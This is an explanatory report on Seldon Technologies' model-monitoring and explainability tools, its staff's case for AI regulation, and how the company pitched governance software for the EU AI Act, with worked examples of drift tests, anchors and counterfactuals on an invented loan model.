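# Seldon Technologies on responsible AI, explainability and model governance

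## Seldon and its tools for monitoring and explaining models, 2014 to 2021

Seldon Technologies was a London software company that helped other businesses run machine learning models in live use. Alex Housley founded it in 2014, and in June 2026 the business passed to TrueFoundry, another software company. Seldon worked in MLOps, the practices and software organisations use to deploy, run, monitor and update trained models. It also published two Python libraries, Alibi Explain for explaining a model's predictions and Alibi Detect for detecting problems in the data a model receives. Its staff publicly argued that companies should explain, monitor and audit their models, and that governments should regulate these models.

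The company grew out of recommendation software. The Next Web's *Seldon wants to make life easier for data scientists* (2014) traced the technology to Rummble Labs, Housley's previous venture, and described a product for media and e-commerce firms, which could run it themselves for free or pay Seldon to host it. Seldon wrote in *Our first year open-sourcing machine learning* that it had released its code in February 2015 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, and that some enterprise tools would follow under a paid licence. This division between free code and paid extras lasted until a licence change in 2024.

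Three years after the first release, Seldon (2018) announced Seldon Core, free software for serving models on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. A team packages a model, and Seldon Core gives it an address where other programs can send requests. Seldon promoted it as a way for data scientists to spend less time on performance problems and more time building better models. The paid product, Seldon Deploy (later Seldon Enterprise Platform), added oversight. According to Seldon, its features include access controls and audit logs that record who did what and when.

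Amadeus Capital Partners' *Machine Learning DevOps company Seldon raises £7.1m Series A* (2020) names Capital One, TripAdvisor and Postmates as users and reports significant adoption in financial services. It is an investor's copy of Seldon's press release. OpenUK's *Case Study* (2023) adds Ford, PayPal and Johnson & Johnson.

### What server monitoring misses

Ordinary software monitoring tracks response time, request volume and server load. These measures can all be normal while a model's predictions are wrong, because a bad prediction is returned in the same format and just as quickly as a good one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes machine learning systems as tending to "fail silently" when their inputs change.

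In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to score loan applications on ten features, including income, existing debt and missed payments. The bank trained the model on customers who walked into branches. When it opens a website, a younger, poorer group starts to apply, but the server dashboard shows no change.

*Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) is a short survey of problems and available tools, with no experiments. Its five authors all worked at Seldon, and it appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper covers four areas: the model's performance, the statistics of incoming data, outliers and drift, and explanations of predictions.

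Performance matters most and is often the hardest to observe, because measuring it requires labels, the true outcomes to compare with predictions. An advertising system gets labels almost immediately from whether people click. A medical imaging system needs specialists to label scans, which is slow and costly, and the specialists may disagree. Labels are even harder to get for the invented bank, because a borrower may take years to default and an applicant the bank turns away never produces a label.

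Operators can send true outcomes to Seldon Core's /send-feedback endpoint for comparison with predictions. Even when these labels arrive promptly, someone still has to choose the period over which to compute accuracy and the threshold at which a drop should trigger an alarm. Klaise and colleagues warn that such thresholds need domain knowledge and can easily produce false alarms.

Without labels, operators rely on proxies such as the average and spread of numerical inputs like income, the frequencies of categories like employment type, and the mix of predictions. But statistics on one feature at a time miss changes in the relations between features. For example, the distributions of incomes and loan sizes might each look the same as last year even though the largest loans now go to the lowest earners.

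Outlier detection identifies individual inputs that are unlike anything in the training data, because models are often overconfident on such inputs. This is difficult because operators rarely have labelled examples of the outliers they want to catch. The authors call detection without such labels "far from solved" for real-world data such as natural images, and they cite studies in which models that estimate the probability of an image gave higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. An outlier detector is therefore another fallible model that the operator has to monitor.

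These checks must not slow the service down. In the design that Klaise and colleagues describe, the model responds to each request while a logging component sends copies of the request and response to a separate queue. The detectors read from that queue and can scale independently of the model.

### A drift test, step by step

Drift is a change in live data, compared with the training data, that can make predictions unreliable. According to Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* documentation, one of the drift detectors in Alibi Detect compares a reference sample with a recent batch, one feature at a time.

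For each value z of a feature, the test takes the share of the reference sample at or below z and the share of the new batch at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any value:

Z = max |F_reference(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the bank keeps 1,000 training applications for reference and compares them with 500 recent ones. Half the reference applicants earn £30,000 or less, compared with 62% of the recent ones. If no other income has a wider gap, Z is 0.12. The test converts Z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both samples came from the same population. Here it is about 0.0001. For existing debt, the gap is 0.08 and the p-value is about 0.03.

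A threshold of 5% would count both features as having drifted, but the bank is running ten tests. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% per feature and lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to just under 5%. With the correction, income still counts as having drifted, but debt does not. A bank that ran the corrected test every day would still get a false alarm about every three weeks.

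The correction keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even when features are correlated, because the chance that any of ten events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Rabanser and colleagues chose it for that reason and call it conservative, because it reduces false alarms but misses some real shifts. Seldon's detector also offers a looser correction that tolerates an expected fraction of false positives. Seldon's *alibi detect.cd.tabular* documentation describes a companion detector that uses a chi-squared test to compare counts for categories such as employment type.

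None of this shows that the model has got worse. With 100,000 applications on each side, a gap of one percentage point would pass the corrected threshold but might not change a single lending decision. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. They suggest training a second classifier to tell old data from new, collecting true labels for the examples it most confidently assigns to the new data, and checking the original model on those. This works for photographs, which a person can label immediately, but a loan can't be labelled until it has run its course.

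A drift detector can also miss a real decline in performance. In a recession, the same kinds of people may apply for the same loans but default more often. A test on inputs cannot detect this because the inputs have not changed. Klaise and colleagues list the missing link between these label-free signals and actual performance among the main open research topics. For the bank, a drift alarm is a reason to investigate, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still performs well.

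### Explaining a refusal

The fourth area is explanation. A deployed model usually has an address, /predict, that takes an input and returns a prediction. Klaise and colleagues place a second program, the explainer, beside the model, with its own address, /explain. When someone sends an application to /explain, the explainer makes many altered copies, sends them to /predict, and infers from the returned predictions what the original prediction depended on. This is a black-box explanation because it needs no access to the model's internals.

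The same explainer design therefore works for very different models, and explanations use computing power only when someone requests them. Those requests add load to the live model, so the paper suggests running the explainer against a duplicate where the extra load is a problem. To explain last March's refusal, the bank would also need the original application and the version of the model it was using then, so explanation depends on keeping records of both. The paper reports a working version on Seldon Core and on KFServing, a related open-source project, using a method called anchors.

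An anchor is a set of conditions that holds a prediction fixed, whatever the other features are. Take an applicant to the invented bank with an income of £24,000, debts of £12,000 and two missed payments. The model puts the probability of "approve" at 0.20, and the bank refuses. Seldon's *Anchors* documentation describes a search that would run as follows:

1. Alibi Explain sorts numerical features into bands, so that the applicant's income becomes "£28,000 or less", and starts from an empty rule.
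2. It tries adding each condition that is true of the applicant, such as "two or more missed payments".
3. For each candidate rule it holds those features fixed, fills in the rest from training data, and queries the model. The share of these made-up applicants who get the same prediction is the rule's precision. Missed payments alone might score 0.81.
4. It keeps the best candidates and adds further conditions until one reaches the required precision, 0.95 by default. If several do, it returns the rule with the greatest coverage, meaning the share of the population that the rule fits.

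The bank's result might be the rule "two or more missed payments and income of £28,000 or less", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.06. Applicants who fit this rule almost always get a refusal, and about 6% of applicants fit it. The rule is sufficient for refusal, but an applicant can't learn from it what would bring approval.

Anchors are less helpful close to the model's decision boundary, where they grow long and cover few people. They can also be empty. If the model refused 97% of all applicants, a rule with no conditions would already pass the 0.95 test and explain nothing. Seldon's documentation includes an example from a model that predicts income. The anchor for one low-income prediction is "never married" together with "own child", with a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.13. A lender that found such a rule in its own model might have to justify it, though the output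 does not mark marital status as an improper ground.

A counterfactual explanation comes closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what change in the facts, ideally the smallest possible, would have reversed the decision. Their example is a borrower who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000.

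Seldon's *CF* documentation turns that idea into a search for a new input X′ that makes this quantity small:

(f(X′) − p)² + λ · distance(X′, X)

X is the original application, f(X′) is the probability the model gives to the outcome the applicant wants, and p is the target for that probability. The first term falls as f(X′) approaches p, and the second falls as X′ approaches X. The second term adds up the changes across features in a way that favours altering few of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program tries a range of values for λ and settles on the largest that still yields the desired outcome, because a larger λ keeps X′ closer to X.

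For the invented applicant, cutting debt from £12,000 to £8,000 with everything else unchanged might raise the probability of approval from 0.20 to 0.51. If the bank approves anything above 0.5, that is the smallest change that would get the applicant approved. Seldon's example settings, however, set the target probability at 1 and accept only a result within 0.05 of it, so the search would continue until the model's output reached 0.95, perhaps at a debt of £3,000. Reducing debt to that level would make approval more secure but would be much harder for the applicant.

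Distance is also hard to define. There is no natural way to weigh a pound of debt against a missed payment, so the "smallest" change depends on how the bank scales its features. Wachter and colleagues accept that the nearest counterfactual may not be the most useful, since a person can't change some features, and they recommend offering several. They also state that a counterfactual describes the model and need not reflect causes in the world.

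### Alibi Explain in 2021

Seldon released Alibi Explain in May 2019 under Apache 2.0 and built it into the auditing parts of Seldon Deploy. *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, described the library, which then had eight methods.

| Method | What it returns | Access it needs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated local effects | How predictions vary with a feature across many cases | Queries only | Numerical tables |
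| Anchors | Conditions that hold a prediction fixed | Queries only | Tables, text, images |
| Contrastive explanations | Features that must be present, and others that must be absent | Internals, or queries if outputs vary smoothly | Numerical tables, images |
| Counterfactuals | A nearby input with a different prediction | Internals, or queries if outputs vary smoothly | Numerical tables, images |
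| Counterfactuals with prototypes | The same, kept close to realistic data | Internals, or queries if outputs vary smoothly | Tables, images |
| Integrated gradients | Each feature's contribution to a prediction | Internals | Tables, text, images |
| Kernel SHAP | Each feature's contribution, shared out by a rule from game theory | Queries only | Tables |
| Tree SHAP | The same, computed faster for models built from decision trees | Internals | Tables |

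Most of these methods came from other researchers, though Van Looveren and Klaise devised the prototype version of counterfactuals. The authors claim that Alibi is distinctive for its consistent interface, automated tests, and route into live deployment through Seldon Core and KFServing. In their comparison with four other libraries, only Alibi has all seven of the features they chose to compare. Each explanation also includes a record of the settings that produced it, which the authors describe as an audit trail.

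The access requirements in the table limit which methods a lender can use. A lender whose model consists of decision trees could not use the basic counterfactual search, because the model's output changes in jumps and the search has no slope to follow. The basic search also cannot handle categories such as employment type.

Klaise and colleagues also concede that a single method can produce uninformative or misleading explanations, and they cite work on manipulating a neural network to fool the methods that interpret it. They propose combining several methods, which should help compensate for the weaknesses of any one. This helps less when the methods disagree and someone has to choose between them, or when the firm under audit controls both the model and the explainer. Neither paper tests whether people who receive these explanations make better decisions.

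### Reliability, trust and bias

Three of the four areas in the workshop paper are about maintaining the quality of the service by detecting when accuracy has fallen, the data has changed, or an input is too unusual to rely on. Explanation serves that purpose too. When a detector flags an unusual application, an explanation can help staff decide whether to act on the model's output. The 2021 paper also names data scientists debugging models as one audience for explanations.

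Klaise and colleagues give the other reasons almost entirely in their discussion of explanation. They write that explanations let users build trust in predictions, and that being able to verify which factors counted adds "a layer of accountability". They also raise the risk of bias, since companies increasingly adapt models that others trained on data the companies didn't choose, and these models can contain harmful patterns. Their examples are unrepresentative training sets in computer vision and gender stereotypes in Word2Vec, a widely used numerical representation of words. But the computer vision study they cite found disparities by comparing accuracy across groups of people, which none of the eight methods in Alibi Explain does. An explanation can show that marital status influenced one refusal, but a separate measurement is needed to find out whether the model treats married and single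 applicants differently overall.

Trust is an awkward goal because an explanation can raise confidence in a flawed model. Seldon's *Introduction* to the library gives the example of risk analysts who check that a model relies on the features a human would use. If the analysts share the bias in the data, the model passes their check and the explanation reinforces the bias.

The accountability in these papers is mostly to the operator. The users who verify predictions are the people running or relying on the system, and the only outsiders the 2021 paper mentions are regulators who audit models. A colleague, Alejandro Saucedo, took up regulation as a cause in its own right in articles from 2020 onwards. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, had wanted explanations to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it and learn what to change. Seldon's researchers adopted the counterfactual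 as a technique, but neither of their papers discusses how a refused applicant would get to see one or use it in an appeal.

Seldon's marketing claimed more than its researchers did. The press release that Amadeus Capital Partners carried in November 2020 said the technology helped ensure that algorithmic decisions are "transparent and ethical". Anyone with access to the /explain address does get some transparency, but the bank would have to judge for itself which grounds for refusing a loan are ethical.

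## The call for regulation and ethical principles, 2020 to 2022

In articles from 2020 onwards, Alejandro Saucedo, Seldon's engineering director, argued that the law should compel companies to follow good practice when they build and run AI systems, rather than leave them to settle ethical questions like these alone. He wrote for outside publications under his own name and Seldon job title, and Seldon reposted the articles on its website. He was also chief scientist at the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning, a separate organisation whose principles he promoted.

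### The case for a law

Saucedo set out the argument in two articles. *Ensuring artificial intelligence is humane and regulated* (2020) appeared in Open Access Government no later than 5 August 2020, when Seldon reposted it. A Canadian website, Justicia (2020), summarised it the next day. *Humane AI requires a regulatory regime* appeared in Information Age no later than August 2021, because Seldon's list of posts, which is in date order, places the repost between entries from August 2020 and August 2021.

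Both articles start with the harm biased data can do. A model learns from records of past decisions and can repeat the prejudice in them. Saucedo's main example is predictive policing in the United States, where he says falsified data has biased many systems against ethnic minorities. In *The top three risks posed by AI*, an undated article for ITProPortal, he also cites a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on data mostly from men. The tool favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common in men's CVs.

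The other harm is blurred responsibility. Saucedo asks who is to blame if police wrongly arrest someone because of a model's output. It might be the officer who acted on the prediction, the department that had nobody checking the model, the compliance officer who approved it, or the developer who deployed it. Each can blame another, and the arrested person has to work out whom to pursue. In Information Age, he makes the same point with the example of a self-driving car that knocks someone over.

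Saucedo believed specialists already had ways to reduce both harms. They could choose more representative training data, ask experts in the field to test the model, use explanation tools, and include a person in the process who takes responsibility for the outcome. He compared this with cyber security, where no single measure makes a system unhackable but good routines remove many weaknesses.

He wrote that all this takes time and money and brings in no immediate revenue, while companies tend to favour short-run profit. He praised the voluntary standards of the engineering body IEEE and the standards organisation ISO but thought self-regulation would not be enough. He wanted legislation "similar in scope to GDPR", the EU's data protection law. The EU then had no law specific to AI. He also expected good regulation to help the industry by increasing confidence and stability, which would attract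 investment and create jobs.

The argument depends on the claim about profit, which both articles assert without evidence. Saucedo's ITProPortal article even says companies have selfish reasons to behave well, because bias can damage their reputation, and a model they can't explain may expose them to fines and be harder to use across the business. It praises "self-policing approaches like open source" but also calls for regulation. These positions are compatible because a company risks a fine only if there is a law to break, and it risks its reputation only if someone discovers the problem, which a single refused borrower can't easily do.

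Saucedo, by contrast, told the business news site BusinessCloud in an undated interview that most misuse of machine learning comes from "lack of best practice" and not from malice. If ignorance is the main cause, training and published guidance could prevent much of the harm without a new law. Legal requirements matter most where companies know what they should do but will not pay for it. Saucedo never estimated how much misuse came from each cause.

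He was also vague about what the law should contain. The two articles list practices to encourage but no regulator, penalty or test of compliance. In the BusinessCloud interview he said the rules should be proportionate, so that a system for predicting legal sentences would face more rules than a prototype with one user. He did not say whom the law should hold liable for the wrongful arrest. Putting a human in the process gives the victim someone to blame, but that person may be a junior reviewer with no power to change the model.

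### Four principles for teams

Saucedo also gave advice that teams could follow before any law was passed. Seldon posted his *Principles for Responsible AI* (2022) on 19 January 2022, and the technology site VentureBeat carried the same text. He rewrote it for the trade site Telecoms.com as *Four principles for deploying AI responsibly* (2022), which Seldon reposted on 21 July. Both versions cover human augmentation, bias evaluation, explainability and reproducibility, four of the Institute's eight principles.

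Human augmentation means keeping people involved in an automated process, in proportion to the risk. Saucedo asks teams to start with the manual process they want to replace and identify the legal, social and moral harms that automating it could cause. They then decide where a person should check, correct or take over from the model. A film recommender needs little human involvement, but a loan model needs more, so an underwriter might review its decisions.

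This could be expensive for the invented bank in the previous section. Suppose the model refuses 400 applicants a day and an underwriter can properly review 40. Checking every refusal would take ten underwriters. Checking only the close calls, perhaps 60 a day with an approval probability between 0.4 and 0.5, would take two. But then no human would review the applicant whom the model scored at 0.20, even if the model was badly wrong about that person. The principle calls for closer review of loans than of films but leaves the bank to choose between these two schemes, and the cheaper one is tempting for the reason Saucedo gave in his case for a law.

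Saucedo rejects the goal of an unbiased model, because a model works by discriminating between right and wrong answers and so has to favour some patterns over others. In Saucedo's example, a model learns to prefer proteins that fold in a certain way, which is a useful bias in medicine. Saucedo says teams should look for unjustifiable biases, such as those based on race, sexuality or nationality, first in the training data and then as they train, evaluate and operate the model.

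In *Bias vs Fairness vs Explainability in AI* (2021), a post on its blog, Seldon said policymakers should decide which biases are unjustifiable, and that they would have to define fairness for each use. Seldon thought the obvious technical fix, deleting sensitive features, could fail because a model may be able to infer nationality from a name, and because a sensitive feature is sometimes needed to correct for a disadvantage elsewhere in the data. The post also describes a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals, using university admissions as the example.

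The same conflict could arise at the bank. Suppose 60% of older applicants score above the approval threshold of 0.5, compared with 40% of younger ones. The bank could equalise the approval rates by lowering the threshold for younger people to 0.42. It would then lend to a 28-year-old who scores 0.45 and refuse a 50-year-old who scores 0.48. An explanation tool can show how the model reached either score, but not which policy is fair. Saucedo's claim that experts already have the tools to reduce bias therefore holds only once someone has chosen a policy.

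Under the explainability principle, teams should involve domain experts, make predictions clear enough for them to judge, and have them help choose measures of performance beyond accuracy. In the Telecoms.com version, Saucedo says he means experts in social science and the humanities as well as technical experts. He also includes monitoring under this principle.

Reproducibility means that running the same model on the same input again gives the same result. It requires the ordinary engineering discipline of preserving the code, the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the software environment with its settings, and the input in its original format. A change to any of these can alter the output, and a borrower's appeal against a refused loan may depend on reproducing it.

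### Talks, meetups and Parliament

Saucedo was speaking about bias before he worked at Seldon. *Alejandro Saucedo*, his 2019 speaker profile for the programming conference EuroPython, lists jobs at Eigen Technologies and the Institute but none at Seldon. His biography for *A practical guide toward algorithmic bias and explainability in machine learning*, a talk at an O'Reilly conference that year, doesn't mention Seldon either. By 2020, EuroPython listed him as Seldon's director of machine learning engineering.

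The O'Reilly talk already contained much of the later advice. Using automated loan approval as an example, Saucedo divided undesired bias into societal bias, which exists before anyone builds the model, and statistical bias, which enters afterwards. He argued that every non-trivial system has some bias, so the aim should be to set good objectives and come close to meeting them, with help from experts in the field.

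A notebook called *explainability and bias*, from his talk at PyData London in 2019, has the code for a similar loan example. It isn't clear whether he had joined Seldon by then. The notebook gives him a Seldon title, but he may have added that later. The example has three stages:

1. In data analysis, the XAI library compares loan outcomes by gender and ethnicity, and builds a test set with 300 people for each combination of gender and outcome.
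2. In model evaluation, XAI reports the model's performance separately for men and women, and Seldon's Alibi library explains individual predictions.
3. In production monitoring, Seldon Core serves a model and an explainer side by side.

The comparison between men and women fills a gap in Alibi, whose explanation methods don't measure performance by group. Alibi contributed an anchor, a rule that nearly guarantees a prediction. For one applicant, a separated woman of 52 who worked 60 hours a week, the model predicted a refusal with a probability of 0.86. The anchor was "separated", "female" and "no capital gain", with a precision of 0.97. A lender who saw that rule would have good reason to investigate the model for sex discrimination.

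However, when the notebook explains the same model's prediction for the same woman through Seldon Core, the rule is only "separated" and "female". The anchor search draws random samples, so its result can vary between runs. Saucedo's four requirements for reproducibility would cover this only if the team counted the random seed, which fixes those samples, among its settings. Otherwise, a lender might reproduce the refusal exactly but give the applicant a different explanation the second time.

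At Seldon, Saucedo and Ryan Dawson ran a monthly Tech and Ethics meetup, which moved online in spring 2020. Seldon announced sessions on healthcare, on responsible business and climate change, and on data for the public good, as well as one with Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin who works on AI and ethics. These subjects go well beyond running models, though the meetup did not commit the company to anything.

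Seldon also described itself as a "guest advisor" to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), an informal group of MPs and peers, in *Seldon Technologies*, a case study by Cambridge Innovation Capital, one of its investors. The group's programme for 2023 and 2024 lists nine sponsors and nine advisory board members, none of them from Seldon (APPG AI, 2023). It does not name the group's expert advisers, and Seldon may have held the role earlier, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

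### Seldon's commercial interest

A law requiring companies to monitor their models, explain predictions and keep records would have given many of them a reason to buy Seldon's software. Saucedo came closest to a sales pitch in ITProPortal, where he wrote that the technology that monitors and explains AI must keep up as AI grows more powerful. He was working for a supplier of such software when he wrote his guest post for VentureBeat, which describes these posts as "neutral, non-vested deep dives". His byline disclosed the job, and none of his articles recommends a Seldon product by name.

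Some of his advice would have done little to help Seldon's sales, since a customer who followed it might deploy fewer models. According to BusinessCloud's paraphrase, his main point was that more technology cannot solve bias and that companies need to bring back human expertise. He wanted ethics boards to approve sensitive uses. If a human could not review a process, he asked, "should you even be automating that process?" In the investor's case study, by contrast, Seldon said its mission was to speed up the adoption of machine learning, and reported that customers had cut deployment times from months to minutes.

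Saucedo's 2019 talks are also evidence against purely commercial motives, since he held the same views on bias while working elsewhere. They don't settle whether his support for regulation was commercial, because the O'Reilly summary and the PyData notebook contain no call for a law. A supplier can also gain from rules that slow its customers down if those rules make more companies willing to use AI. Saucedo predicted that effect when he wrote that regulation would bring confidence and investment.

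The objection is therefore strongest against specific duties, such as monitoring models or keeping explanations. These would create demand for Seldon's products, so requiring them should rest on evidence that they would help the people whom models affect. Seldon had much less to gain from expert review and ethics boards, which mostly need staff rather than software.

Saucedo also pointed buyers to the Institute's AI-RFX Procurement Framework, which turns its principles into a questionnaire for suppliers. He said it could separate mature businesses from those "selling snake oil". Such a questionnaire gives customers some protection without a law, but it would also favour suppliers that already had monitoring and explanation tools.

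### Who uses the explanations

Saucedo wrote in Open Access Government that explanations would make models clearer to laypeople and let the teams using a model know "exactly why" it reached a decision. Seldon's own researchers promised less. Klaise and colleagues warned that a single method can mislead.

In a talk abstract in the University of Manchester's *ADSAI 2022 Invited Speakers*, Umang Bhatt, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, reported research showing that organisations used explainability more narrowly in practice. Most deployments helped machine learning engineers debug their models, and few were for the people affected by them. The abstract does not give the number of organisations studied or the size of the majority. Bhatt also reported on a day-long workshop where academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers looked for a shared language for discussing explanations,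 because little work had helped these groups do so with one another.

This finding supports part of Saucedo's case. If companies build explanations mainly for their own engineers, outsiders may need a law to get any. But the finding also shows how a loosely worded law could fail. A bank could install an explainer, use it only for debugging and call its model explainable, while rejected applicants still got no explanation.

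Giving experts explanations doesn't guarantee better decisions either. At the same conference, Melanie Fernandez Pradier of Microsoft Research presented a study of how clinicians choose antidepressants. The researchers compared each clinician's choices under several conditions, with and without help from a model, and found that recommendations and explanations could make those choices worse. Saucedo's human reviewer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but this result suggests that an explanation can sometimes lead the reviewer to repeat them. The study covered only one medical task, so the effect on an underwriter could differ.

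David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, raised a broader problem in another of the University of Manchester abstracts. He argued that many people who wanted to put AI principles into practice had focused too much on documents and audits and neglected the habits and culture of the organisations involved. Saucedo's checkpoints and questionnaires are open to that criticism. His demand for social scientists and ethics boards partly answers it, provided they have the power to stop a project.

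### The harms Saucedo had in mind

All of these articles and the BusinessCloud interview mention bias, and nearly all mention lost accountability. In Information Age, Saucedo said one of the most sinister possibilities was that AI might weaken accountability inside powerful organisations while perpetuating unjust biases. His examples are decisions about loans, mortgages, jobs, arrests and prison, along with injuries from self-driving cars.

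The articles cover other harms in a sentence or less. Several mention invasion of privacy and the use of AI by criminals or other malicious people. The Open Access Government article adds job losses and effects on mental health, the ITProPortal article mentions the danger of a "Big Tech" monopoly on innovation, and the VentureBeat article mentions "catastrophic errors", which Saucedo doesn't describe further.

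None of these texts discusses losing control of an advanced AI system that pursues its own ends and resists correction. The closest passage is in Open Access Government, where Saucedo warns that nobody will answer for the result when organisations delegate decisions entirely to AI. In proposing remedies, he also assumes that a person who spots a bad prediction can overrule it.

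## The EU AI Act as a reason to buy governance software, 2021 to 2025

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the kind of AI-specific law Saucedo had wanted. In June Alex Housley, by then Seldon's chief executive, gave a talk on what such rules would mean for companies that run machine learning models. According to the abstract on the events site Hyperight, he would explain how organisations could protect their deployments with "powerful monitoring capabilities" and prepare for changing regulation by minimising the risk their models pose.

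Saucedo's articles had mostly been about the people models harm, while Housley was offering to protect the company that runs the model. Monitoring serves both aims when it catches an error that would have hurt a customer, but a bank could also keep perfect records of discriminatory refusals.

The Act sorts AI systems by what companies use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2025) says all other systems face no requirements, and cites an estimate made during the drafting of the proposal that these would make up 85% of AI systems. The Act could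 therefore give only a minority of companies a strong reason to buy governance software.

### Seldon's advice on the proposal

Seldon wrote the undated blog post *The EU AI Act and its Potential Impact on Enterprises* while the Act was still a proposal, and expected the law to take effect "as early as 2023". The post most likely dates from 2023, because it uses the name Seldon Enterprise Platform, whereas Gartner's 2023 market guide still used the older name, Seldon Deploy. The forecast was too early, as legislators reached only an informal agreement in December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to europeansources.info.

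Seldon named four features that would help customers comply:

- audit logs of who deployed which model, and when
- custom policies and rules for deploying and using models
- a full history of model versions and their predictions
- a model catalogue that can trace a prediction back to the training data

Seldon noted in brackets that the last feature depends on other tools supplying the information. Suppose a customer of the invented bank from the earlier sections disputes a loan refusal. Seldon's records could link the refusal to version 14 of the loan model, but they could link version 14 to the table of past loans it was trained on only if the training software had recorded that connection. If a data scientist trained the model on a laptop and kept no notes, the bank couldn't use Seldon's records to identify the training data.

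Explainers are missing from the list, although Seldon had sold them for years and Housley's abstract called explainability "an essential companion to moving to production". This may be partly because the Commission's proposal gave people affected by a decision no right to an explanation. The European Parliament later added one, along with a duty on some users to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. But the proposal did require high-risk systems to produce output that their users could interpret, so explainers would already have been relevant.

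Seldon also told users of Seldon Core, its free software, that they "will be required to build out supporting features" and that its paid platform already had some of these, such as role-based access control. This overstated the duty. The Act regulates the AI system that a company builds, and most systems running on Seldon Core might never count as high-risk. No article names role-based access control, though limiting who can change a model would help meet the cybersecurity requirement. Seldon was right that using open-source software does not remove the obligations for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, includes an exemption for open-source AI systems that does not cover high-risk ones.

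The post recommends Seldon's features for "medium or high-risk applications", but the Act has no medium level, and the post itself lists the levels as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. If "medium" meant limited risk, the features were a poor match, because the rules for that level include telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot, which a deployment log does not do. Seldon also wrote that companies would have to show that their systems followed the Act's "ethical principles". The final Act mentions such principles in its preamble as non-binding background. Its enforceable requirements are more specific, and none is a general duty to be fair.

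The practical advice was sounder. Seldon told customers to assess their risks, look for bias, read the requirements and work with their lawyers, most of which a company could do without buying anything.

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, included Seldon Deploy Advanced in its 2023 market guide to AI trust, risk and security management. Seldon's announcement presented this as recognition, but the guide lists Seldon only as a "Representative" vendor of explainability and monitoring tools, and the announcement includes Gartner's notice that it endorses no vendor.

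Seldon's own claims in that announcement went further than its post on the Act. It said customers could put in place "adequate risk assessment and mitigation systems", ensure high-quality datasets, and give authorities the documentation to assess a model's compliance. The wording closely follows the Commission's public summary of the high-risk requirements, but presents legal duties as product benefits. The claim about datasets is the weakest, because a drift detector uses the training data as its reference and so could not show that the bank's branch customers were an unrepresentative sample.

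### The webinars

Matthew Lowdon of Seldon later presented two webinars on the Act. Neither page is dated, and it is unclear which webinar came first. Seldon's *The EU AI Act* lists Lowdon as Head of Product and refers to "this new law", which suggests 2024 or later. *Europe’s Landmark Regulation* lists him as Principal Product Manager and refers to 2026 as in the future, so it dates from 2025 at the latest.

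Both webinars distinguish providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, who use it, so a bank that builds its own loan model is both. *Europe's Landmark Regulation* adds drift detection and explainability to the logs and version records in the earlier post, which brings Seldon's offer closer to the final law.

The same page invites customers to discuss projects such as fraud detection and personalisation. Neither is a typical high-risk use. Annex III's entry on credit scoring explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and personalised recommendations usually carry no special duties.

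Fiddler, a rival monitoring company, made a pitch similar to Seldon's. In *The EU AI Act*, it offered model explanations for Article 13, monitoring for Articles 14, 15 and 72, and logs for Article 12. It conceded that explaining large language models is still an unsolved research problem.

### Which duties software can meet

Seldon's features, including the two from the webinar, cover the duties in the final Act very unevenly.

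| Article | Duty | Nearest Seldon feature | What the software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider finds, reduces and keeps reviewing risks | Prediction history, drift detection | Supply evidence; people decide which risks are acceptable |
| 10 | Provider uses suitable, representative data and checks it for bias | Model catalogue | Supply evidence of which data the provider used, if other tools recorded it |
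| 11 | Provider documents how the system complies | Catalogue, version history | Supply evidence for part of the file |
| 12 | System can record events automatically | Prediction history, audit logs | Meet the duty, if it records the right events |
| 13 | Provider gives deployers instructions and output they can interpret | Explainers | Supply evidence; people write the instructions |
| 14 | Provider designs the system so that people can oversee and overrule it | Explainers | Supply evidence for a reviewer, but no power to overrule |
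| 15 | System is suitably accurate, robust and secure | Drift detection, access control | Meet part of the security duty; supply evidence on the rest |
| 26 | Deployer follows instructions, assigns competent staff, monitors the system, keeps logs and informs people | Logs, drift detection | Meet the log-keeping duty; supply evidence for monitoring; neither for staffing |
| 27 | Some deployers assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | None | Neither |
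| 72 | Provider monitors the system throughout its life | Prediction history, drift detection | Supply evidence; people interpret it and act |
| 86 | Deployer explains a decision to the person affected | Explainers | Supply evidence for part of the explanation |

Record-keeping is the closest match. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. This is a technical capability, so software can provide it. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs and timestamps, much as Seldon does, but also any changes that users make. For the bank, that would mean recording when an underwriter overturned the model's refusal. That decision happens in the lending process and might never reach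 Seldon's software.

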